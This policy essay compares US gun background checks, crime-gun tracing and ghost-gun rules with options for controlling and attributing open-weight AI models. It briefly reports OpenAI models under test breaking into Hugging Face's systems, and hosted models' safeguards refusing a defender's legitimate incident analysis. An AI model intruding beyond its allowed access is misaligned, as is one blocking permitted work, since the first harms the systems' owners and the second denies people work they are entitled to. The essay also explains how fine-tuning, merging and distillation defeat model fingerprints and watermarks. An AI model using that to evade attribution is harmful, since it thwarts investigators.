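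The FBI counted 116,587 denials in 2023, excluding checks run by states. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, puts the figure for 2024 at more than 110,000. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* shows that checks have become less frequent since the pandemic. The number of checks overstates sales because agencies also use the system for carry permits. In December 2025 there were 2.22 million checks, while the industry's adjusted figure for sales was 1.59 million (Shooting Wire, 2026).

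Denial rates are weak evidence that purchase permits work better than instant checks at the shop. State agencies denied 4.4% of permit applications in 2021 and 1.7% of instant checks, but Illinois alone produced 30,793 of the 40,344 permit denials. Without Illinois, the rate for permits also falls to 1.7%. Illinois may not explain the whole difference, though, because local agencies denied 5.0% of permit applications.

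The system blocks some buyers by mistake and fails to catch others who should be blocked. It searches by name and description, so it sometimes matches a buyer to another person's record. The FBI received 22,615 challenges to denials in 2023 and overturned 28% of those denials. In about a quarter of the successful challenges, fingerprints proved that the record belonged to someone else. The system also misses people whose records never reached it. Giffords points out that states submit their records voluntarily.

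Denied buyers rarely face further consequences, although lying on the form is a crime. ATF's headquarters sent 9,009 denials to its field offices in 2023. By the end of the year, 14 of those cases had led to an indictment and five to a conviction. A buyer denied by one dealer therefore faces little risk in trying to get a gun another way.

### Ways round the dealer

A private sale is the simplest way to get a gun without a background check, since federal law doesn't require one. The Journalist's Resource's *Can universal background checks curb gun violence?* (2019) describes a national survey of 1,613 gun owners, in which 22% of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a check. In another survey, only 46% of people who had sold a gun privately thought they were responsible for finding out whether the buyer could legally own one.

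A straw purchaser passes the background check because the dealer checks the buyer, not the person who will end up with the gun. A thief avoids the check because no seller is involved.

Most people imprisoned for crimes involving guns had used sources of this sort. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2016 survey of prison inmates, 43% of those who had a gun during their offence said they got it on the street or from the underground market. Another 25% said they got it from a relative or friend, or as a gift, and 6% said they stole it. Only 7% said they bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name. Inmates may have reasons to lie about this, and many couldn't know where a gun had been before it reached the street. Nearly all of those guns would have started with a legal sale by a dealer.

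The gun industry takes the figures to mean that dealers are not the problem. One would also expect these figures if dealers' background checks work and push prohibited buyers to other sources. A survey of people who got guns can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it leaves out people who gave up after a denial.

### Did the Brady Act reduce killings?

When the Brady Act took effect in 1994, 32 states had to introduce background checks, while 18 already had similar laws. Ludwig and Cook's 2000 study compared death rates in the two groups from 1985 to 1997. According to The Journalist's Resource, homicide and suicide rates changed little, except that gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. That fall was clearest in states that had also gained a waiting period, so the delay may have mattered more than the check.

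The comparison between states could have missed a benefit of the Brady Act, because traffickers used to buy guns in states with lax rules and sell them in states with strict ones. If the Act disrupted that trade, homicide would have fallen in the 18 comparison states too.

A 1999 study of individuals was more favourable, finding that felons whom the state had refused a handgun had a 20% to 30% lower risk of committing new gun-related or violent crimes. This is compatible with Ludwig and Cook's finding. People who try to buy from a dealer and fail probably commit only a small share of homicides, so even a large change in their behaviour might not be noticeable in a state's overall homicide rate.

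Universal background checks are meant to cover private sales that would otherwise go unchecked. Siegel's comparison of 48 states found no benefit from them unless states also required permits, and studies of single states have mostly had similar results. California has required checks on almost all sales since 1991, when it also barred people with violent misdemeanour convictions from buying guns for ten years. Researchers found no change in firearm homicide associated with the two policies. A 2018 study found no clear change in gun homicide or suicide after Indiana and Tennessee repealed their universal checks. A much-cited 2016 paper in *The Lancet* estimated that universal checks could cut gun deaths by 57%, but it compared states at a single point in time. When two RAND researchers corrected what they considered serious errors in it, none of its main conclusions remained statistically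 significant.

Poor compliance probably helps explain why universal background checks have shown little effect on homicide. In a 2018 survey, 17% of Californians who had bought their latest gun in the state since 1991 said they had done so without a check. A national survey put the figure at 22%, but it covered a different period, so the gap of five percentage points is only a rough guide. If requiring universal checks means that only about one more sale in twenty is checked, a large effect on homicide would be surprising. Guns also come in from other states. Gun shows cluster in counties just across the border from states with universal checks, and homicide reductions linked to checks or permits are smaller in counties near states that have neither.

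RAND nevertheless rates the evidence for dealer and private-sale checks as moderate. This conflicts less with the disappointing studies than it seems to. The rating requires that no equally strong study contradict the favourable ones, and a study that finds no clear effect in two states doesn't contradict them, because its margin of error usually includes a useful reduction. The studies also measure different things. Some compare checks with no checks, while Siegel and others estimate what a universal check adds, without a permit, in a country where dealers already run checks. If a study counts permit states among those with private-sale checks, its estimate for the checks will include some of the permits' effect. It is reasonable to believe that dealer checks do some good and to doubt that extending them on paper to private sellers does much more.

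### What predicts that a gun will turn up in a crime

California keeps records of gun sales and of the guns that police recover, so researchers can see what happened after buyers passed the background check. Robinson, McCort and colleagues (2024), in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, followed about 4.3 million handguns sold between 1996 and 2021. Police recovered some 38,000 of them in crimes from 2010 onwards, or 0.8% by the researchers' calculation.

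The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time after the sale, police were twice as likely to recover a handgun with the trait as an otherwise similar one without it.

| Trait | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Gun previously reported stolen | 8.93 |
| Gun previously reported lost | 2.99 |
| Buyer arrested for a major property crime in the past ten years | 2.36 |
| Buyer arrested for a major violent crime in the past ten years | 2.10 |
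| Cheap make of handgun | 1.71 |
| Buyer's first handgun | 1.34 |
| Dealer: each extra percentage point of sales that became crime guns within the year | 1.22 |
| Dealer: each extra percentage point of applications denied | 1.04 |
| Dealer: more than 20% of sales to police, compared with 10–20% | 0.79 |

The buyers with arrests had passed California's check, since an arrest alone usually doesn't disqualify anyone. A stricter check could use arrest records, but most of the people it refused would be harmless. If 0.8% of all handguns are recovered in crimes and a violent arrest doubles the risk, more than 98% of guns sold to people with such an arrest will not be recovered in a crime. Recovery also depends on where police look. Robinson and colleagues found large differences in recovery rates by the buyer's race, which partly reflect patterns of policing, and a screening system trained on this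 data would reproduce them.

The buyer's history was no longer a warning sign once the gun had left the buyer's hands. For handguns whose last recorded owner no longer had them, the ratio for a past violent arrest was 0.83 instead of 2.10. Half of the handguns recovered in crimes turned up more than two years after the last known purchase, and a background check at sale can't show whether a gun will be stolen two years later.

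Inspectors can use dealers' denial records to decide which shops to visit first, without judging any individual buyer. A shop with a denial rate ten percentage points higher than another's has a ratio of about 1.04^10, or 1.48, for each gun it sells. Perhaps such shops attract straw purchasers as well as people who fail the check.

Inspections are the reason to expect dealers to run checks properly. ATF carried out 8,472 inspections in fiscal year 2025 and found no violations in 54% of them. It recommended revoking the licence in 83 cases, about 1%, though another 881 dealers gave up their licences or had gone out of business. The violations were mostly paperwork errors, but they included 23,415 cases where a dealer failed to obtain a completed buyer's form, which a dealer needs to run a proper check.

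### Who could be the dealers of AI

Model hubs are the closest equivalent to gun shops, because most people get their weights there. But a hub usually gives the files away, often to people who haven't logged in, and never meets its customers in person. Companies that host models know more, because they have an account and a payment method for each customer and can see requests if they choose to. A cloud provider that only rents out machines knows who pays the bill, but normally not which model the customer runs. Payment firms see only services that charge money.

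The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months studying how American firms use Chinese open-weight models, and their chairmen published a report on 20 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a US provider's infrastructure to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A rule requiring developers to check their customers would therefore have missed both companies, but the same rule for infrastructure providers would have covered Airbnb.

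### What came back after hubs removed models

Image models offer the best test of removal so far. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to imitate identifiable people, most of which were hosted on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the people imitated, 96% were women, and many of the models were intended for making sexual images.

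In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. If that count is roughly comparable with the count of models removed, about one in seven had reappeared there. Others may have gone to sites that nobody searched. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, since they would no longer come across them on a popular page.

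In 2023, researchers at Stanford found child-abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge dataset used to train several image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. In August 2024, Runway deleted its page for that model from the Hugging Face hub without giving a public reason. A mirror of the same files soon appeared on the hub. Hugging Face had no rule against the new copy because Runway had withdrawn the model itself and the hub had not banned it.

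Hubs could stop more exact copies by comparing each new file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from removed files. They would have to agree to share the list, and the check would miss any file that someone had changed even slightly. Gun dealers have no comparable problem with removed stock coming back under another name.

The European Union has banned one use of such models outright. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to its AI Act has prohibited AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It should work best against commercial apps, which are easy for regulators to find because they need advertising, app stores and payments to reach customers. Those apps probably serve most casual users, such as a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate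 and doesn't know how to run an image model. When someone already runs an image model at home, the regulator has no supplier to fine.

### Liability and procurement rules for Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the White House discussed an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. Officials worried about harming innovation stopped both plans, but Kimi K3's arrival in July 2026 revived interest in restrictions.

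The reported 2025 liability plan would mainly have given hosts a reason to stop offering Chinese models. Suppose a company earns $2 million a year from serving a model and sees a one in a hundred chance each year of a breach that costs $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the company will drop the model. It will drop it for all customers, because nothing in the plan rewarded hosts for checking who their customers were. American gun law takes nearly the opposite approach. A 2005 federal statute shields dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with the guns they sell, but a dealer who knowingly breaks the sales rules can lose that protection. Similarly, protecting hosts from liability if they carry out proper checks would give them a reason to screen customers.

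Later proposals are milder. The White House's framework for testing advanced models before release states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Limits on access and government purchasing were still being negotiated separately in August. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that three people told Reuters in November about a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

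*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen's 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also propose a standard for documenting where a model comes from and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. They cite Huawei and warn that replacing the models later can take months. DoorDash, however, told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

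A procurement bar would probably achieve good compliance, since contractors have a lot to lose and already answer to auditors. It addresses dependence on China and hidden flaws in the models, but it would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, such as an attack on a bank, by people who have no federal contracts to lose.

### Whom a distributor could screen out

A gun dealer's check depends on a list of people the law already bars from having guns. No such list exists for AI models. A model hub could verify identity and age and refuse sanctioned organisations, but beyond that it would have to guess at people's intentions.

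Guessing who intends harm works badly when offenders are rare. Suppose 10 million people download models and 1,000 of them intend serious harm. A screening system that catches 90% of the 1,000 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. The hub would have to refuse or investigate them all. Real systems would probably be less accurate than this.

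A distributor would also need a rule for unfinished checks. The three-day rule for guns is already hard to defend, but ATF can at least retrieve a gun after a late denial. Nobody can reliably retrieve downloaded weights, so a hub that checks its users would have to withhold the files until the check is complete, however long that takes.

Hosting companies are in a better position because they can watch how a customer uses the model and close the account when the requests become suspicious, so they don't have to predict anything at the start. Their checks would reach businesses and ordinary paying customers, but would have the same gaps as a user licence, since people can run small models without a host and use large ones through hosts abroad. Tom's Hardware calls an outright ban on Chinese models "nearly impossible to enforce" for similar reasons.

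According to public reports that the House chairmen cite, the attacker who targeted South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a freely available hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A distributor had a chance to notice this use only if the attacker reached the model through a hosting company instead of running it privately.

Strict checks would also turn away defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Such work usually takes days.

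## Tracing guns and attributing misuse to a model

Background checks are meant to prevent crimes. After a crime, investigators in the United States can usually trace a gun from its serial number to its first retail buyer. Text and code from an AI model carry no serial number, so researchers are working on other ways to trace them to the model.

### From serial number to first buyer

ATF's National Tracing Center is the only US facility that traces crime guns, and it does so only for police with a genuine criminal investigation. If officers find a pistol under a car seat after a shooting, they send the centre its description and serial number. According to a flow chart from ATF (2023), staff first check that the description is valid. They then search the records of the manufacturer, the wholesaler and the shop in turn, until they find the buyer's Form 4473 and can give the police a name. A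 trace often takes only hours.

A shop that closes permanently must send its records to the centre within 30 days. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that staff used the records of closed businesses to complete 46% of all requests in 2022 and 2023. The centre held about 1.3 billion images of these records in June 2025, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), but staff cannot search them by a buyer's name.

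Congress deliberately made the process this roundabout. Since 1979 it has barred ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' records, and in 1986 it banned a federal gun registry. Some large manufacturers and wholesalers let ATF's tracing centre search their electronic records by serial number, but keep the data themselves.

The trace normally ends at the first retail buyer because federal law doesn't require a record of later private sales. Among guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, police found 13% with the buyer and 56% with someone else. For the other 31%, ATF did not know who had the gun. The buyer still had the gun in about 19% of the cases where the possessor was known.

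ATF's *Fact Sheet* lists nearly 655,000 trace requests in fiscal year 2025. According to ATF (2026), roughly 75% of traces produce a usable lead, which is consistent with the 477,401 successful traces it reports for that year, or 73% of requests. A successful trace identifies a buyer but does not by itself solve a crime. Of guns recovered inside the United States in 2023, 80% were traced to a buyer.

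In May 2026 ATF proposed to let dealers destroy sales records after 20 or 30 years, and to destroy closed dealers' records itself 20 or 30 years after receiving them. ATF argues that old records matter less and less. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun-control group Everytown, replies that some 50,000 traces a year still rely on records more than 20 years old. ATF's figures mostly support her. The share of successful traces that used such records fell from 27% in fiscal year 2014 to 11% in 2024, but mainly because police traced far more new guns. The number of these traces fell only from 56,620 to 49,920. At first, fewer than 50,000 traces a year would be lost, because ATF would keep closed dealers' records for at least 20 years after receiving them. A record of a 2004 sale that arrived in 2020 would survive until at least 2040.

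### What California learned from its crime guns

Time-to-crime is the time between a gun's last known purchase from a dealer and the day police recover it as a crime gun. If someone buys a pistol in March 2021 and police seize it in June 2023, its time-to-crime is two years and three months, even if the buyer sold it privately after a week. ATF regards a time-to-crime of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking. In 2023, 49% of traced guns fell below that threshold, so a short time-to-crime is weak evidence that any single gun was trafficked.

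California has better data than ATF because dealers there must report almost every transfer to the state, including private ones. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) linked those records to reports on 381,213 crime guns that police recovered from 2010 to 2021. The median time-to-crime was 14.9 years counted from the first sale, as in an ordinary ATF trace, and 12.8 years counted from the last recorded transfer.

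Over the period, the median time between sale and recovery fell from 15 years to 4 for handguns recovered in violent crimes, and the share recovered within a year of sale rose from 7% to 33%. Trafficking may explain some of this, but Californians also bought three times as many handguns in 2020 as in 2010, so more of the guns recovered in crimes would be new anyway. The national figures fit the sales explanation, since the median fell to 2.1 years in 2021 and rose to 2.9 in 2023, after the pandemic surge in sales had passed.

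Some dealers do seem to be worse than others, but the difference is much smaller than raw counts of crime guns suggest. Campaigners often cite a 1998 ATF finding that 1.2% of dealers had sold more than 57% of crime guns, and in California 10% of dealers accounted for 95%. But big shops sell more guns of every kind. After Laqueur and colleagues adjusted the California figures for sales volume, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25% of crime guns.

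Theft was a fairly small source of crime guns. Owners had reported about 8% of these guns as stolen, and only 15% of all guns reported stolen were found during the study. Some thefts go unreported, so the true share of crime guns that were stolen is probably higher.

State records showed a California sale for between 40% and 43% of recovered handguns in each year up to 2019, but for only 33% in 2020 and 28% in 2021. More of the guns were coming from other states, and more had no serial number. The researchers could not see which states the out-of-state guns came from because the Tiahrt amendments, a set of federal restrictions, have limited the sharing of ATF's trace records since the early 2000s. Detailed research elsewhere has mostly been confined to single cities. California avoided part of the problem by requiring local police to send their crime-gun reports to the state as well, which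 keeps the reports available for research.

### Solving crimes, finding suppliers and deterring resale

Tracing helps solve a single crime most directly when the person who committed it also bought the gun. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his rifle behind. A trace identified the buyer, whom police had not suspected, and they arrested him within hours. ATF chose this case to show that tracing works, but the 13% figure suggests that such cases are unusual. If the buyer no longer has the gun, detectives can still ask who took it.

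Finding a bad supplier takes many traces. In an investigation near Atlanta, a dealer reported young men paying cash for large numbers of rifles. Traces led to more straw purchasers and to other dealers who had sold the same style of gun. Investigators traced about 116 guns and charged nine people over a ring that supplied Mexican cartels. Dealers must tell ATF when they sell two or more handguns to one buyer within five business days. Nearly 10% of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 came from multiple sales.

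The evidence that tracing deters people from reselling guns is much weaker. An owner who sells to a criminal might worry that police will trace the gun back to them, but can claim that it was lost or stolen. Only 15 states require private owners to report a loss or theft. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence on laws that require the reporting, recording or registration of gun sales as inconclusive. On laws that require owners to report lost or stolen guns, it found no studies that met its standards.

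Maryland tried a more expensive way of tracing. A gun leaves small marks on each cartridge case it fires, so from 2000 the state required a test-fired case with every new handgun and stored images of the marks. In theory, police could then identify a gun they had never found. Maryland collected more than 300,000 cases at a cost of about $5 million, and gave up in 2015 without solving a crime through the database. The database left out older guns and guns from other states, and even a perfect match would have led only to the first buyer. ATF's national network compares cases from crime scenes with one another and with test shots from recovered guns. This makes more sense because most guns are never used in a crime.

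Canada required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns as well as handguns. By 2002 its auditor general expected the whole firearms programme, which also licensed owners, to cost more than a billion Canadian dollars. Parliament abolished the registry for rifles and shotguns in 2012. Homicides with these guns had been falling since well before the registry opened, and researchers have not found a clear further drop attributable to registration. A full register records who last owned a gun, which an American trace does not establish, but the person who used the gun in a crime may never have registered it.

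### Identifying a model from its files

A hash is the closest thing a model has to a serial number. It is a short code that software computes from the entire contents of a file, so identical files have the same hash. Investigators who seize a disk can compare the hashes of its files with those of known releases in minutes. But any change to a file changes its hash, so this method can't identify a derivative that nobody has catalogued. Hubs trying to block re-uploads by hash have the same problem.

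Model hubs also let uploaders name the model that a derivative came from, and can then show a family tree. These records depend on uploaders' honesty and leave out models that people modify in private.

Researchers can recover some of the missing links from the weights themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes methods that use weights to reconstruct a family tree of models, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. One approach uses singular values, which describe how strongly a table of weights W stretches its inputs in different directions. If someone disguises a model by reordering its internal units, W becomes PWQ, where P and Q only shuffle rows and columns, so the singular values stay the same.

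*SELF* (2025) builds a signature from such values. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 so heavily that its performance deteriorated badly, but the distance between its signature and the original's stayed below 17, which they considered low. The developer doesn't have to prepare the model for this kind of method, so it can also work on models that are already public.

Mapping a whole hub this way would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues. An investigator with one unknown model would need only about 1,500, one for each mainline model that Lambert and Brand track. Existing methods mostly assume that a model has a single parent, so they handle merged models badly. They also largely neglect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may have a different structure from the original, with no corresponding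 weights to compare.

### Fingerprints hidden in a model's behaviour

A developer can also train a model to respond to a few secret prompts with answers that no other model would give. This hidden behaviour is called a fingerprint, and anyone who knows the prompts can test for it without seeing the weights. The usual measure of a fingerprint is the share of secret prompts that still produce the expected answer.

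*FPEdit* (2025), *DNF* (2026), *KinGuard* (2026) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) each propose a new fingerprint and test how well it lasts. *DNF* and *KinGuard* also test two older ones, Chain&Hash (HashChain in *DNF*) and IF, with partly contradictory results:

| Change to the model | Fingerprint | What remained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 samples from each of two datasets | Chain&Hash | 0% | *DNF* |
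| Same | IF | 100% | *DNF* |
| Fine-tuning on three datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 samples | Chain&Hash | Nothing | *KinGuard* |
| Same | IF | Unreliable | *KinGuard* |
| Fine-tuning on general and medical data | Prompt2Fingerprint | Nearly all, in most models | *Prompt2Fingerprint* |
| Merging with another model | Chain&Hash | Little, in roughly even blends | *DNF* |
| Same | IF | Much more than Chain&Hash | *DNF* |
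| Merging with a mathematics model | IF | Rapidly erased | *KinGuard* |
| Same | KinGuard | Near 100% | *KinGuard* |
| Merging with a clean chat model | FPEdit | Less as the clean share rose | *FPEdit* |

The two teams agree about Chain&Hash but not about IF, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the models and settings. Each team also has an interest in showing that its own fingerprint lasts. The merging tests in *KinGuard* and *FPEdit* used a model with 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 400 times the size, and results may differ at that scale. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets is also a milder test than a deliberate attempt to remove the fingerprint.

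A fingerprint may be enough to identify a model even if only half of it survives. Suppose a developer plants ten secret prompts in a model, each with an expected answer, and an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of giving each answer. If five prompts still work, the probability of at least that many matches by luck is about 252 × 0.001⁵, or less than one in a trillion. This assumes that the matches are independent, which they might not be if the prompts are similar.

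If a developer gives each approved recipient a copy with a different fingerprint, it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. This is much like a gun trace, which also leads to the first recipient, who may not be the criminal. Fingerprinting can't work this way for a public release in which everyone downloads the same file.

### Watermarks in text and code

Investigators often have only a model's output, and a watermark is then the most direct clue to which model produced it. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the software slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations higher, and a count at least that high would occur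 by chance in about one in 90,000 unwatermarked texts.

Watermarking works well when the provider runs the software. Someone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off, because it is part of the program that picks the words, not part of the weights. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite tests by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) in which such watermarks could become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Casper and colleagues add that even sturdier ways of marking a model remain vulnerable to distillation. Short texts and code are harder to watermark in any case, because they give the software fewer choices of words.

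Few developers seem to use any of these methods. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of language models released in 2025 and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's origin. Some of the models could still have a fingerprint, since a developer might keep it secret.

### An attack on a hospital

Suppose criminals send phishing emails to a hospital's staff and then use a malicious script to lock its patient records. One person fine-tuned an open-weight model for such attacks, and another used it to write the emails and the script. Investigators want to identify the model, the person who modified it and the person who used it.

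At first, investigators have only the emails and the script. If the developer included a watermark and it survived the fine-tuning, the emails might identify the original model, but not either person. Hashes and fingerprints can't help yet, because investigators have neither the model file nor a way to send prompts to the model.

When police seize a server that holds a model's weights, they can check whether the file's hash matches a derivative on a hub. If it does, the derivative's page may lead them to the uploader's account, although the name on it could be false. If it doesn't, they can probably identify the parent model by comparing the weights with those of known models, and a fingerprint can confirm the result. Police are more likely to find the user through login records, payments and messages on the same server, as in any other computer crime.

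The investigation would be much easier if the criminals had used a hosting company. Investigators could use its logs to link the requests to an account, a payment method and an internet address, and to identify which model was used. If the customer had uploaded the derivative model, the logs might also lead to the person who made it.

| Method | What investigators need | Model | Modifier | User |
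|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | Enough text and the key | Sometimes | No | No |
| File hash | The exact file | Yes, if catalogued | Only through an upload | No |
| Record of descent | A match on a hub | Yes, if the entry is honest | The uploader's account | No |
| Weight comparison | The weights | Usually the parent | No | No |
| Fingerprint | Access to the model and the secret prompts | Yes, if it survives | No, unless copies differ | No, unless copies differ |
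| Hosting logs | The right company and surviving logs | Yes | Sometimes | The account |

Logs are better because a host records the use itself, whereas the other methods identify the tool. But criminals can use stolen accounts, the host may be in a country that won't cooperate, and old logs may have been deleted. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 logs for 30 days, and a hospital may discover an intrusion later than that.

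Attribution could also help to find bad suppliers, even when it doesn't identify an individual. Suppose investigators link 50 attacks to a popular derivative with 10 million downloads and 10 attacks to an obscure one with 20,000. That is 5 attacks per million downloads for the popular model and 500 for the obscure one. A hub should look at the obscure model first, just as California's inspectors should look beyond the shops that sell the most guns. Downloads are a poorer denominator than gun sales, though, because they measure use only loosely.

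## Ghost gun kits and home-made model derivatives

Ghost guns are privately made guns without serial numbers, so police usually cannot trace them. Most of the ghost guns that American police recover began as parts that a company sold to someone who finished the gun at home. Until 2022, the company usually did not have to run a background check on the buyer. Open-weight models raise a similar problem because anyone can turn a lawful download into a derivative that the original developer never tested.

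### How kits escaped serial numbers and buyer checks

The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that can fire or "may readily be converted" to fire, and also the frame or receiver of such a weapon. It doesn't define a frame or receiver, and for years ATF did not regard some unfinished ones as firearms. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that companies could therefore sell these parts, alone or in kits with the other components, without a serial number or a background check. Buyers who finished the guns didn't have to mark them either, because federal law requires only licensed businesses to do so. A felon who built one still broke the law by possessing it, but no dealer had a chance to refuse the sale.

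Police recovered 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to Fletcher and colleagues. The 2023 figure equals about 4% of the trace requests ATF now receives in a year. Recoveries grew by about 85% a year up to 2021, when they reached 19,273, and by about 19% a year afterwards. Part of the early growth may reflect police learning to recognise and report these guns. ATF's totals also vary with the method of counting. Its yearly figures for 2017 to 2021 add up to 37,980, while TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) cites an ATF total of about 45,240 for 2016 to 2021. The extra year can't plausibly account for the difference of more than 7,000 guns.

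California accounted for 55% of the recoveries from 2017 to 2021. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,147 ghost guns that police in Los Angeles and San Diego linked to crimes in 2020 and 2021. About 74% of the cases involved weapons offences, such as carrying a gun illegally, and 15% involved violence. Drug offences were more common in San Diego (15.1%) than in Los Angeles (8.8%), perhaps because of smuggling across the Mexican border. The researchers write that ghost guns in Los Angeles were more likely to be involved in violence, but in their figures violence accounts for 14.6% of cases there and 15.6% in San Diego.

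One company, Polymer80, made the parts for 84% of the ghost guns in the study. Nationally, it accounted for 88% of the recovered ghost guns in ATF's figures on manufacturers, although nearly 100 manufacturers were in the business. The study has no comparison group of ordinary guns, so it can't show whether ghost guns are used more violently. All its data also predate the change in federal rules.

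### The 2022 rule and the 21-minute kit

ATF issued a rule in April 2022 that took effect that August. A parts kit now counts as a firearm if someone can "readily" turn it into a working gun, and an unfinished frame counts if someone can readily finish it. Companies that sell such products need a licence and must add serial numbers and check buyers. The rule defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy". ATF weighs eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and money the work takes and how easy the missing parts are to get. It can also consider any tools, instructions and marketing the seller supplies. Raw materials are exempt, and people may still make unmarked guns for their own use.

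Gun makers and others sued before the rule took effect, and two lower courts agreed that ATF had exceeded the Act. The Supreme Court reversed them 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion used the example of Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which someone who had never seen it before had made into a working gun in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that "weapon" names a thing with an intended function, and that people often use such words for unfinished things, such as calling a flat-packed table a table. The Act also expressly covers starter guns, which are made to fire blanks, and some kits take no more work to make operable than a starter gun does. The Court applied similar reasoning to a nearly complete frame that needed only minor work with common tools.

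Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. Thomas made a good textual argument that Congress had put "may readily be converted" into the definition of a weapon but had written nothing similar about frames and receivers. The majority replied that the Act's requirement for serial numbers would make little sense if it applied only to finished frames. Alito objected mainly to the majority treating the case as a facial challenge, meaning a claim that the rule was unlawful for every product it covered.

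To defeat the facial challenge, the government only had to show that the Act covered some of the products, and the 21-minute kit was enough. The Court did not decide whether the Act also covers a kit that takes a skilled person a whole day to build, or a frame that needs expensive machinery to finish. ATF or a court will have to rule on each of those cases separately.

### Where the rule stands now

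The case then went back to Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge whose earlier decision the Supreme Court had reversed. On 17 August 2026 O'Connor held that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms and was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reported that the order protects only Defense Distributed, a company that sells gun parts, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Even for them it covers only certain Defense Distributed products. Other sellers still have to follow the rule.

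The administration had defended the rule in court, but a week after the decision it was still considering whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust in* (2026). ATF wrote in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May, that it was still conducting legal reviews of its more technically challenging rules and might propose changes. California and Giffords, which support gun control, also went to court over the rule and lost their case on 21 August, according to Stempel's *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (2026).

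O'Connor's point about vagueness has some force. The eight factors have no weights and no cut-off, so a seller can't tell from the rule alone when a piece of plastic becomes a firearm. *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'* (Knighton, 2026) quotes the gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook, who notes that a federal appeals court found the phrase "may be readily assembled" too vague in 1998. Halbrook concedes that the problem is somewhat smaller in criminal cases, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what made the weapon illegal. A seller can also ask ATF to classify a product before selling it.

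### Ten million home-made guns

Fletcher and colleagues estimate from their December 2024 survey, the first national one on privately made guns, that 2.9 million adults own about 10.1 million such guns, including 4.9 million without serial numbers. The survey question covered any gun "put together from parts", so some respondents may have counted rifles they assembled around a finished, serialised receiver from a dealer. The 4.9 million figure is therefore the better estimate of ghost guns.

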